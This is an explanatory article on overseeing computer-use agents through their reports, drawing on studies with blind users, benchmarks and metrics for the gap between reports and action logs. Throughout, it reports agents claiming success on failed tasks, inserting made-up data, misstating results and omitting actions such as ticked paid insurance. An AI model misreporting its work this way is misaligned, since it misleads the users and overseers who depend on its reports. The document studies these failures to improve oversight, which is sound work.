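# Supervising a computer-use agent when you cannot see its screen

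## What does it mean to supervise an agent by its report alone?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a computer's screen and sending clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. People use such agents to fill in online forms and update customer records, and many never watch the work. Someone on the way to the airport might tell a phone, "Book me a room near the conference centre for Friday, under 150 euros", and hear ten minutes later, "Done, it's booked." That person would hear the same words whether the agent had booked the right room, picked the wrong Friday, or clicked the last button and mistaken a loading page for a confirmation.

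Eyes-off supervision means overseeing an agent without seeing its screen, relying only on what it says. The agent's narration is everything it tells the person: the plan it announces, any running commentary, and the closing message, or report, on what it did and what resulted. A success claim is a statement that the task is done, like the one in the hotel example. Whether to believe it depends on what other evidence exists to check it against, which depends on how these agents run.

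### The loop and its records

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step on incomplete information. At step $t$, the computer is in state $s_t$, which covers every file, window and setting. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, usually a screenshot, sometimes with the accessibility tree, a text listing of on-screen buttons and fields that screen readers use. From the observation, the instruction and its recent history, the model reasons about what to do and outputs an action $a_t$, such as a right-click at pixel (300, 540). Software outside the model executes the action, the computer moves to state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new screenshot. The loop runs until the agent issues a special action, DONE or FAIL, or reaches a step limit.

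Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, includes a sample turn. After seeing a desktop, the model, Claude, writes "I'll open the web browser to find a picture of a cat", then requests a left click at coordinates 512, 742 and a new screenshot. The developer's application runs both calls in order and returns the results. Current agents can send several calls in one turn, so describing them as taking one action per screenshot is a simplification.

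The agent's environment is "partially observable" because the agent sees only one screen at a time. If the hotel's payment processor rejects the card an hour later, no screenshot from the run will show it. The person on the phone hears only what the agent inferred from its screenshots, so even a careful and honest agent can be wrong about the result.

The software around the agent, called the scaffold or harness, can keep its own record. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses only this kind of record. For each step, the monitor receives the screenshot, the agent's reasoning text, the action, the amount of change on the screen, the duration of the step, the number of output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) and the length of the reasoning. The reasoning text differs from the other items because the software stores it but the agent wrote it.

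A run leaves four records to compare. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of coding agents, covers three of them: the plan, the report, and the action log, which lists the executed actions. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the scaffold writes the action log as the agent makes each call. The fourth record is the end state, the condition of files, pages and accounts once the agent stops. In the hotel case, that is the reservation in the hotel's system and the charge on the card. The agent's actions helped produce the end state, but its report cannot change it.

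Neither of the two independent records, the action log and the end state, is enough on its own. A coding agent's log names files and commands, but a computer-use agent's log may hold little more than "click, 512, 742", and the supervisor needs the screenshot from that moment to know whether the button was "Reserve" or "Cancel". Even if the agent did click "Reserve", the card may have been declined. The end state shows whether the reservation went through, but it may be in someone else's database, and it doesn't show what the agent did along the way.

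### Four properties that come apart

People who call an agent's report "good" may have any of four things in mind.

| Property | What it compares | Hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The end state with the instruction | The hotel holds a room for Friday at 140 euros |
| Faithful report | Each claim in the report with the records | "The site declined the card, so I booked nothing", and that is what happened |
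| Complete report | The actions taken with the report | The agent also mentions that it opened an account on the booking site |
| Fit with what the user wanted | The end state with the person's purpose, stated or not | The room has step-free access, which the traveller needs but forgot to request |

In the declined-card example, the agent faithfully reports a failed task. An agent can also book the room successfully but claim it compared six hotels when it opened only two. "Done, it's booked" can be faithful and still omit the new account and a no-refund rate. Fit is the hardest to check from records because what the traveller wanted isn't written down. Only the traveller can judge it, and only after hearing which choices the agent made.

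Users seem to want some kind of completeness. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed users and expert deployers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on people's own machines. Participants often thought the agent was risky in general but could not say what it could access or what would remain after they removed it. They consistently wanted to know afterwards what it had touched, changed, downloaded and opened, and why.

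A report that listed every click would be too long to be useful, so the agent has to choose what to include. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) treats this as part of a "reduced-supervision paradox", in which an agent is more useful the less a person has to watch it, but less watching means more reliance on records, checkpoints and independent checks. A concise result can hide when the decisive action occurred, and the system that acted may also explain and validate its own act. In the paper's audit of 63 public papers and documents about agents, 37 clearly described monitoring traces and only 4 clearly described an independent validator. The sample favours well-documented systems and covers only what their makers disclose, so it cannot establish which controls exist in private, but it suggests that outsiders can verify very little.

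### Who supervises this way

Blind users always have to supervise an agent by its report alone, even if a screen reader lets them inspect some results afterwards. Sighted people mostly do so by choice, and current products encourage them to.

The simplest case is the developer Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe, who hands over a task, steps away and "returns to a message". With Dispatch, a feature of Anthropic's Claude apps, users can do the same from a phone. Anthropic's announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer*, invites them to assign a task, turn to something else, and later open the finished work on the computer. According to Anthropic's help page, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Claude sends the outcome, such as a spreadsheet or memo, "rather than showing you every step of the process". Users get a push notification when the task is finished or when Claude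 needs a go-ahead. They can also schedule tasks, such as checking their email every morning, which then run without a new instruction that would prompt the user to look.

In Dispatch, a user can click into a session for its details, so supervising without watching is the default, not a technical necessity. Anthropic warns on the same page that a manipulated instruction or a phishing link could set off actions that are "difficult or impossible to undo", and opening the session an hour later would not help with those.

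According to OpenAI's *Computer Use* documentation as of May 2026, Codex users could enable "locked use" on a Mac, which lets the agent operate desktop apps after the Mac has locked, using a task started from another device. The software covers every display while Codex works and locks the Mac again if anyone touches the keyboard or mouse. This is a sensible protection against passers-by, but it also prevents a user standing in front of the computer from watching. OpenAI advises users to stay present for payments, credentials and account settings, which, read literally, rules out having the agent pay for a hotel while the user is in a taxi. A user who returns to check the work may also find gaps, because changes made through desktop apps may not appear in the review pane until the app has saved them to disk and the project tracks them.

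People who run several agents at once work without watching some of them, even at their desks. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* describes multiple agents working in parallel on one Mac while its owner does other things. A person could follow one of them closely but could hardly follow them all.

The supervisor may also be another agent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes the model as a lead agent that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, and at that scale the lead presumably works mostly from their reports. A model can also depend on reports of its own earlier work during a single long job. When its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, fills up, the usual remedy is to replace the earlier material with a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement acknowledges that each such summary can leave out details about why a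 fix failed, so OpenAI lets the model keep running notes and search the earlier text. The model can therefore go back to the record when the summary seems incomplete, which most people on a phone cannot do.

### How often the work is right

How much the report matters depends partly on how often these agents fail. The standard test is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks that Xie and colleagues built on a real Ubuntu desktop, in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the Thunderbird mail client. When the agent stops, a script written for the task checks the end state, such as whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser or whether a spreadsheet contains the right table. In 2024 the best model succeeded on 12.24% of tasks and people on about 72.36%. Those people were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the software before, so an experienced office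 worker might do better.

Agents have since passed that mark. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, Kumar and colleagues list Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from the same month, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%.

These tasks are short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 longer tasks, with a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one of them, the agent has to follow a tutorial, use an old reimbursement portal, find the amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, react to a message that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency. One agent averaged 318 tool calls per task. In the eyes-off case, the user may get only a sentence or two about all of this.

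Scripts grade each of these tasks against an average of about 27 checkpoints. The strict score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the strict score on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 20.6% on the strict score and 54.8% on the partial one. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 41.7% and 77.9% on a revised set of the tasks, according to Anthropic figures reported by the software company Vellum.

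The newest results are higher again. In November Anthropic listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 89.3% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. These are all partial scores, and they are hard to compare with other tables. OpenAI gives Astra 72.6% on the offline part of version 2.0, and notes that its Claude figures come from the official settings rather than the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1.

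The strict score matters most to someone who hears only "Done", because an expense claim that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints may still be sent back by the finance department. The typical failures on *OSWorld 2.0* would also be hard to catch from a report alone. The agents handled individual clicks well, but they dropped stated constraints, guessed where they should have asked, and skipped verification. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. An agent that never checked the total on the claim can't report that the total is wrong, and Kumar and colleagues found that most failed runs in their own system ended in a success claim. The 7% figure comes from June models that are no longer the best, so the current share may well be different.

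The scoring scripts make mistakes too. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, mostly because the script had rejected a valid result. An agent that claimed success in such a case was right. Qian looked only at failures, so the audit doesn't show how many passes were undeserved. Checking only the end state also misses how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scores more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 gets 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

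None of these scores measures whether the agent's report is accurate. In the original OSWorld, 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible by design, and the agent's own verdict can earn credit only on these, where the right answer is to declare failure. On the other 339, an agent that leaves the files in the right condition gets the same score whether its closing message is accurate or invented.

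## What happens when blind people use agents that operate the screen?

A screen reader turns the contents of a display into speech or braille, one element at a time. Blind people can use most software this way, but slowly, so an agent that can carry out a plain request for them is attractive. But with each task, it also puts them in the position of the traveller who hears "Done, it's booked". In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week, then compared what the agent reported about each task with what had happened on the page.

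### A week of requests

The participants were an accountant, a teacher, a software engineer and a school administrator, and none had used such an agent before. The agent was a modified version of TaxyAI, an open-source browser extension running on OpenAI's GPT-4. It worked from a screenshot and a simplified text version of each page, and listed its steps as it went. The researchers told it not to take risky steps, such as paying for an order, on its own.

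Participants made 638 requests, of which 576 were feasible tasks, on 40 platforms. Of the rest, some were greetings or compliments, a few were questions about what a site could do, and 28 asked for something impossible, such as booking a hotel on the website of the department store Target. The agent marked 484 of the feasible tasks (84%) as completed, but two annotators who checked the screenshots and logs found that only 189 of those 484 were correct.

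| Agent's status | What the annotators found | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The agent could not finish | 92 | The task needs drag-and-drop or a deeply nested menu |
| Completed | Correct | 189 | Only one option on the page matches the request |
| Completed | Execution failure | 113 | The agent adds "the cheapest" item without sorting by price |
| Completed | Underspecified request | 107 | The user names two airports but no travel date |
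| Completed | Several valid options | 75 | Several products tie for the lowest price and the agent picks one |

Participants got the same signal in all 484 "completed" cases. In an execution failure, that signal is false, and someone who reads through the shop's prices with a screen reader can discover the error. The 182 cases in the last two rows are harder to catch because the report may contain nothing false. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, several tied for the lowest price, and the agent put one of them in the cart. "Done" was accurate, but the participant had no reason to object without knowing that other flavours, some with better ratings, were available at the same price. That information was only on a page the participant had not read.

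Missing details also stay hidden. When TaxyAI searched for a flight from San Francisco to Austin, it accepted the site's default date, cabin class and number of travellers. A sighted person looking at the form would probably notice the wrong date. Someone who hears only "completed" has to remember, unprompted, every field such a form might contain.

Peng and colleagues then interviewed the participants about some of their own tasks. In 95% of cases where the agent had acted without clarifying what the participant wanted, the participant had not realised there were several valid options. One said that without the interview, "I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price." In most of the few exceptions, the request had left out something obvious, such as the time of a meeting. The interviews covered only six tasks per person, half of them ambiguous, so the 95% is a rough figure.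 The study also had no sighted comparison group, and sighted people who had left the room might have done no better.

The share of the agent's success claims that were wrong depends on what counts as a failure. It is 61% if every arbitrary choice counts, 45% if the 75 ties are treated as successes because the agent did what the words asked, and 23% if only clear execution failures count. The strictest count is the relevant one for a person who wanted a different flavour, but it doesn't measure whether the agent told the truth.

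Even so, participants liked having the agent alongside their screen readers. On the interview tasks, they took an average of 42 seconds with the agent and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone. They also completed more of the tasks, 40% against 25%, though with 24 tasks in all, the difference is about four tasks. Working five times faster gives users a good reason to tolerate some errors, especially errors they never learn of.

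### What better models change

The Morae error rate is out of date because the agent ran on GPT-4-era models. The leading agents now pass about 90% of the short desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified. They would probably finish most of the 92 tasks that TaxyAI gave up on and avoid most of its 113 execution failures.

The ties and missing details are less likely to go away as models improve, because two bottles of water can still cost the same. A more capable model could ask the user or mention the alternatives, but the mid-2026 agents tested on *OSWorld 2.0* still guessed when they should have asked.

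*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, May 2026), a small case study, shows the same thing with a product then on the market. A 31-year-old engineer with very little sight used Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, by voice. On a public administration form, Comet filled in invented data without asking him. On a shopping site, it chose a product option without telling him there was a choice. It gave him no sound or speech while it worked, so during one long delay he knew it was still running only because he could make out a coloured animation at the edge of the page, which a totally blind user would have missed. He was still optimistic about such browsers and praised the fluid conversation. One session with one expert can't show how often any of this happens.

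The best recent source on how often these agents succeed is *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a three-week diary study. Eight blind people gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications to a prototype agent designed to work with screen readers. The agent ran on GPT-5 and succeeded on 52.5% of them. Four other models did no better when the researchers re-ran the same commands. This rate has probably changed, since GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's best model. It is still a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts of everyday performance, because people's own commands are rarely worded as carefully as those in a benchmark.

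The agents in that study clicked the wrong elements, planned badly, lost track of conditions in the request, and failed to stop at the right point. Lost conditions are a particular problem for someone who relies on the agent's report, because an agent that has lost track of "under 150 euros" may report success without mentioning the price.

Not being able to see the screen matters even when a mistake is entirely the model's fault. One Morae participant wanted a slide background in light purple, a favourite colour from before losing their sight. In a test of that kind of task, Operator, an agent OpenAI released in early 2025, reported that it had turned the background purple when it was light blue. A sighted user would have caught the mistake at a glance, but a blind user might have presented the slides without finding out. A current model would be more likely to get the colour right, but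 it wouldn't give a blind user any new way to notice the errors it still made.

### Taking over from an agent

A sighted person who sees an agent about to confirm the wrong purchase can stop it and take over. A blind user "has no equivalent monitoring channel", according to *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026). The problem is worse because web actions often change a page before the user can inspect the result, as *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) notes. A blind user who suspects a mistake must therefore first work out what state the agent has left the page in.

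How hard an agent is to supervise depends partly on whether it uses the computer in a way the person could follow. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as making a chart in Excel or putting a 10-inch frying pan in a Walmart cart, for *A11y-CUA Dataset*. They then gave the same tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the time the best general-purpose model on OSWorld-Verified, under three conditions: with mouse and keyboard, with the keyboard alone, and with the screen magnified to 150%.

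| Who did the tasks | Success | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision participants | 85% | 211 seconds |
| Sonnet 4.5, mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Sonnet 4.5, magnified screen | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

The agent could take 100 steps in the two restricted conditions and only 50 in the ordinary one, so the step limit doesn't explain the drop. Under magnification, it often lost sight of the controls it needed and could not work out which way to move the view. The keyboard-only condition was easier than real screen-reader use because the agent could still see the entire screen. A screen reader was running, but the agent couldn't use its speech. The 41.7% therefore measures how well the agent could operate Windows without a mouse, and the agent would presumably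 have done worse if it couldn't see the screen.

Even with a mouse, Sonnet 4.5 was slower and less accurate than the blind and low-vision participants, who had used screen readers for an average of 14 years. This seems to conflict with the fivefold saving in the Morae interviews, though the tasks were different. Waiting five minutes for an agent may also be less tiring than pressing about 180 keys. Agents have improved a good deal since then.

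The more lasting problem is keyboard focus, the point on the screen that will receive the next keystroke. Screen-reader users rely on focus roughly as sighted users rely on their eyes and the mouse pointer. The blind participants moved it with Tab, arrow keys and shortcuts, and never used the mouse. When they switched between applications, focus often jumped, and they had to work out where they were before they could continue. An agent that clicks on coordinates also moves focus, so a person who takes over halfway would have to work out where they are without having made any of the moves.

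If an agent used only the keyboard, as screen-reader users do, they could follow its actions more easily. But Sonnet 4.5 failed on more than half the tasks that way, though it usually succeeded without that restriction. After a dialog box opened, the keyboard-only agent often kept sending keystrokes to the wrong window. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did not test a handover from agent to user, so how difficult it would be is inferred from separate recordings of people and agents. They argue that, while agents remain unreliable, users need a shared understanding of the state of the task to take over and recover from mistakes.

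The recordings also show that in all three conditions the agent often completed every intermediate step but left out the last one, such as pressing "Save" or "Apply". The blind participants, by contrast, waited for the screen reader to finish, repeated actions to confirm the outcome, and listened for words such as "Saved" or "Added to cart" before moving on. The agent's omission matters to anyone returning to its work, because an unsaved document can sound finished through a screen reader but is lost when the program closes.

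### Checking the agent's word

A coding agent should be relatively easy for a blind person to supervise, because the files it changes and the output of the programs it runs are text that a screen reader can speak. In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) followed 16 screen-reader users of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, through one supervised task and two weeks of their own work. Copilot's Agent mode plans a job, edits files and runs commands by itself.

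During the supervised task, one participant's chat panel showed a successful result while the terminal, the separate pane for program output, showed an error. The participant noticed only after the interviewer pointed it out. Two others wanted Copilot to put results from the terminal into a report, but it inserted made-up data, which they also noticed only after a reminder. "How can we verify it?" one of them asked. "It can lie." Another participant gave Copilot a file containing several tasks and didn't realize it had done only the first until told.

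In each of these cases, the evidence was on the participant's own computer, in a form their screen reader could read. Participants missed it because it was in another pane or because nothing in the chat gave them a reason to look. At home, they would have had no interviewer to point it out.

Participants also spent almost 12 minutes of an average hour-long task reviewing Copilot's output, more than on any other activity. Six of the 16 asked Copilot to help with the reviewing, for example by checking whether its own tests covered enough. Participants sometimes had trouble telling whether Copilot was still working. When Copilot needed permission to run a command, its editor, VS Code, announced "Action required" and then went back to repeating "Progress", so participants didn't know that Copilot was waiting for them.

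In the first session, participants used Agent mode 72 times and Ask mode, in which Copilot needs explicit confirmation before it changes a file, 22 times. After two weeks, 12 of the 15 people who returned for the final interview often used Ask mode, and 10 often used Agent mode. The size of the shift is uncertain because the first figures are counts of uses and the later ones are counts of people. Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to a growing desire for control.

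People who use an agent by voice don't even have text to consult. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026), 12 Korean adults shopped on Naver Shopping by speaking to Operator. All were totally or almost totally blind and had lost their sight after birth. A researcher typed in what they said to avoid speech-recognition errors.

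Participants could handle about three products at a time, fewer than the five that earlier research on voice interfaces had suggested. Because they couldn't reread speech, they repeatedly asked for a double-check before anything went into the cart. They worried that the agent might have invented or misread a product's details, and they had no way to find out. A double-check can catch a misheard request, but an agent that rereads the same page may well repeat its own mistake. All 12 participants also asked for popularity rankings and review summaries, which let them rely on the judgement of people who had seen the products. The study excluded payment, so it can't show whether they would have trusted the agent to spend their money.

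A blind user's own knowledge is sometimes the best check available. In interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision people said they were somewhat sceptical of AI descriptions because they generally could not verify them. They found errors most easily in subjects they knew. One participant caught a wrong measurement that way, although the system had given no hint of uncertainty. Such knowledge would not have helped the Morae participant with the sparkling water, since hardly anyone knows what else a shop has in stock at the same price.

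Blind people may also blame themselves for an agent's mistakes. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* describes a "self-blame bias", in which blind users of image-description tools assume that they took a bad photo when the AI got it wrong. Similarly, a person who receives the wrong flavour, or a flight on the wrong day, could easily decide that they phrased the request badly. In the 107 underspecified Morae cases, they would have been partly right. If users do blame themselves, their complaints will understate how often agents go wrong.

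## How can the gap between the report and the actions be measured?

Measuring the gap requires comparing agents' reports with records of their actions, because user complaints understate how often agents go wrong. In the Morae study, two annotators did this by hand. Larger studies automate parts of the process. They split a report into claims, choose a record to check each claim against, match the claims to that record, and compute a score. The result depends on the choices made at each step.

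### Splitting a report into claims

A claim is a statement that someone could check. "I filtered for rooms under 150 euros and booked the cheapest" contains at least three claims: that the agent applied a filter, that it made a booking, and that no matching room cost less.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to list the claims in coding agents' closing messages and sort them into actions ("I edited the file"), outcomes ("the bug is fixed") and non-actions ("I did not modify the config"). One matching log entry can support an action claim, but an outcome claim needs evidence of the result, such as a test run. A non-action claim holds only if no log entry records the action the agent says it didn't take, so checking it requires a complete log.

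A claim can also lack support without being false. If the agent says the hotel confirmed the booking but the last screenshot shows a loading page, the hotel may still have confirmed it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond them, and leave a claim unresolved if the records can't settle it. They studied 395 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then taken back or corrected. Even among these, 56 remained unresolved. A researcher who counts such claims as false will report a higher error rate than one who leaves them out.

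People can also disagree about how much support is enough. In one session, a coding agent said that installing software packages had created a lock file, which lists the packages' exact versions. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation had succeeded. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because installation normally creates that file. Their automatic checker, FaithDetector, rejected it because the agent had never looked for the file afterwards.

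### Choosing the record

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls evidence "attested" if it shows the state of the task and "asserted" if it shows only what the agent intended or claimed. A screenshot taken after a click is attested evidence of the click's effect. A screenshot from before the click is only asserted evidence of that effect, and so is the agent's message that the task is complete. The paper's checking system can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but it can't mark a requirement as met on asserted evidence alone.

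For the hotel booking, each record answers a different question:

| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | The agent sent a click to a certain point on the screen | Whether the page responded |
| Screenshot after the click | The site displayed a confirmation | Whether the hotel is holding the room |
| The hotel's reservation system | The hotel is holding a room for Friday | How many hotels the agent compared |

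An action log can include actions that had no effect. *Claim Laundering* (2026) uses test cases from WebShop, a simulated online shop, in which the log contains clicks on the required product options but the page still shows them as unselected. A person who checked the agent's claim "I chose the blue one" against that log alone would wrongly accept it.

Even a success message from the website may not prove that the task is done. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a success response that the researchers had forged. It declared the task finished without checking the order status. The log would support a report that the agent had submitted the return, but not a report that the return was on its way.

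Logs also differ in how much detail they keep. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separates coverage, which is whether a log mentions an action at all, from fidelity, which is whether it keeps enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log entry for a database query is of little use without the query's contents, as is "click, 512, 742" without the screenshot. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges review 150 failed runs with screenshots and then without them. Without the screenshots, the first judge changed 12 verdicts and the second changed 13. The number of cases in which the judges found that the benchmark had wrongly rejected a valid result fell from 14 to 8 for the first judge and from 10 to 6 for the second.

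Other claims are best checked against the log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review every file in a folder, then computed from the logs which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had received at least one line from it that appeared nowhere else in the folder. A judge model (a language model used to assess the reports) then decided only whether the agent had claimed a full review, admitted a gap, or left the gap unmentioned.

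This design is attractive because the judge model never has to work out what the agent did. The standard is also lenient, since one line is enough for a whole file. A similar test for a booking agent could count the hotel pages in its screenshots and check the count against the agent's claim, such as "I compared six hotels".

### The formulas and a worked example

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define four measures that compare an agent's plan $P$, its action log $L$ and its report $R$. Suppose a booking agent leaves these records:

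- **Plan:** search, filter, sort, book.
- **Log:** search, sort, open a listing, close a pop-up, tick paid insurance, type name, type email, type card number, continue, book.
- **Report:** "I searched, filtered, sorted and booked."

Three of the measures treat the records as sequences, and two of those use the longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the longest list of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The LCS of the plan and the log is "search, sort, book", which has a length of 3.

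**Divergence** is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order:

$$\mathrm{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|} = 1 - \frac{3}{4} = 0.25$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of steps in the plan. Divergence depends on the order of the steps. If the agent had sorted before searching, the LCS would have had only two steps and divergence would have been 0.50.

**Omission** is the share of logged actions to which no claim in the report refers:

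$$\mathrm{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions that a claim refers to}}{|L|} = 1 - \frac{3}{10} = 0.70$$

The report makes four claims. The log contains the search, the sort and the booking, but nothing that matches "filtered", so one claim in four is unsupported.

**Recoverability** is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give a language model the report, ask it to list the implied actions, and score the list with $F_1$, a standard average of precision and recall. A literal reader of the booking report would list search, filter, sort, book. Three of those four steps are correct, so precision is 0.75, and they make up three of the ten logged steps, so recall is 0.30:

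$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 + 0.30} \approx 0.43$$

**Repair** is how much more the report resembles the plan than the log:

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|} = \frac{4}{4} - \frac{3}{4} = 0.25$$

A positive score means the report is closer to what the agent planned than to what it did. In this example, the agent has repeated its plan in the past tense.

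Both fractions in the repair formula have the length of the report as their denominator, because reports are usually much shorter than logs. With a symmetrical measure, $2\,\mathrm{LCS}(A,B)/(|A|+|B|)$, the match between report and log would be lower just because the log is long. The truthful report "I searched, sorted and booked" would then have a repair score of about 0.40, instead of the zero it gets from the formula above.

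The example scores individual steps, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich convert the steps into six broad types, such as READ, WRITE and EXECUTE, before computing every measure except omission. This makes plans, logs and reports comparable, but it can hide false claims. If a similar scheme for booking sites counted searching, filtering, sorting and opening a listing as READ, and booking as WRITE, the plan would become READ, READ, READ, WRITE. The converted log would contain that whole sequence, so divergence and repair would both be zero even though the agent never filtered anything.

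What counts as the plan can also be unclear. Some coding agents keep a formal task list and also announce their next steps in prose. In the 535 sessions with both, the two plans had an average $F_1$ agreement of 0.275. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich combined them, and note that either one alone would have given different divergence values.

### What the scores miss

Four possible reports on the same booking show what the measures can and can't detect:

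| Report | Unsupported claims | Omission | Repair | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I searched, filtered, sorted and booked" | 1 of 4 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| "I searched, sorted and booked" | 0 of 3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.46 |
| "I searched, sorted, typed your email and booked" | 0 of 4 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.57 |
| "I searched, sorted, ticked paid insurance and booked" | 0 of 4 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.57 |

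Removing the false claim about filtering leaves omission unchanged, because omission measures coverage rather than accuracy. The last two reports get identical scores, although most travellers would care about the insurance and few would care that the agent typed their email address.

The omission score also depends heavily on the lengths of the report and the log. Each claim can match only one log entry, so "I filled in your details" counts for only one of the three typing steps. In the coding sessions, the median log had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. With those lengths, the score can't fall below 0.93, however well the agent chose what to report. A reader can therefore learn little from a high score without also knowing which actions the agent left out.

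Researchers have measured omission mainly on coding agents, and those scores may not be comparable with scores for computer-use agents. A coding agent can change forty files with one shell command, while a computer-use agent may need dozens of clicks and keystrokes to fill in one form. The computer-use agent's omission score would probably be higher, even if the user learned just as much from its report.

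Little data exists for directly comparing an agent's report with its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered GUI-Odyssey, a public dataset of screen-agent runs, but it stores only action types and screen coordinates, not anything the agent wrote. Some public collections include more, such as the runs that Dong, Ma and colleagues audited, which contain the agent's reasoning at each step. However, that reasoning is not the same as a closing message to a user.

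One way to make omission more useful is to weight each action by its consequences. With a weight $w(a)$ for each action $a$, the formula becomes:

$$\mathrm{Om}_w = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the actions mentioned}}{\text{total weight of all logged actions}}$$

Suppose the insurance and the booking each have a weight of 10 and the other eight steps each have a weight of 1. The report that mentions the email has an omission score of 0.54, and the one that mentions the insurance has a score of 0.21. The scores now reflect what a traveller would want to know, but the weights are a matter of judgement. Someone whose employer pays for travel insurance might give that step a weight of 2.

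A simpler approach is to leave out the trivial steps. *Auditable Agents* counts only "policy-relevant actions", such as file operations, external requests and approvals. This avoids arguments over exact weights, though someone must still decide which actions to count.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the Universal Verifier, a system that scores an agent against a checklist it writes from the instruction. The checklist can't cover everything an agent might do unasked, so the system goes through the run again to look for side effects the user didn't request, such as an added warranty, and deducts points according to how serious they are.

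Researchers can also plant something important and see whether the agent mentions it. Smyth and colleagues put defects in the files their agents had to review, so they could tell when an agent missed a defect because it hadn't read the file. A test booking site could include a pre-ticked insurance box for the same purpose.

Without such an adjustment, the most serious actions barely affect the total. In the coding sessions, only 0.3% of the 355,942 logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. If agents had left all of these out of their reports, the overall share of omitted actions would have risen by at most 0.3 percentage points.

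### How reliable is the judge model?

Simple rules can match a claim that names a file or command to the log. For the rest, which made up about half of the claims in their study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich relied on a judge model. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, without seeing what the judge had decided:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: supported** | 29 | 7 |
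| **Human: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The judge called 67% of these claims supported, and the human coder called 36% supported. They agreed on 55 claims, or 56%, but with these proportions they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore low:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} \approx 0.185$$

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The judge also erred mostly toward acceptance. It accepted 37 claims that the human rejected and rejected only 7 that the human accepted.

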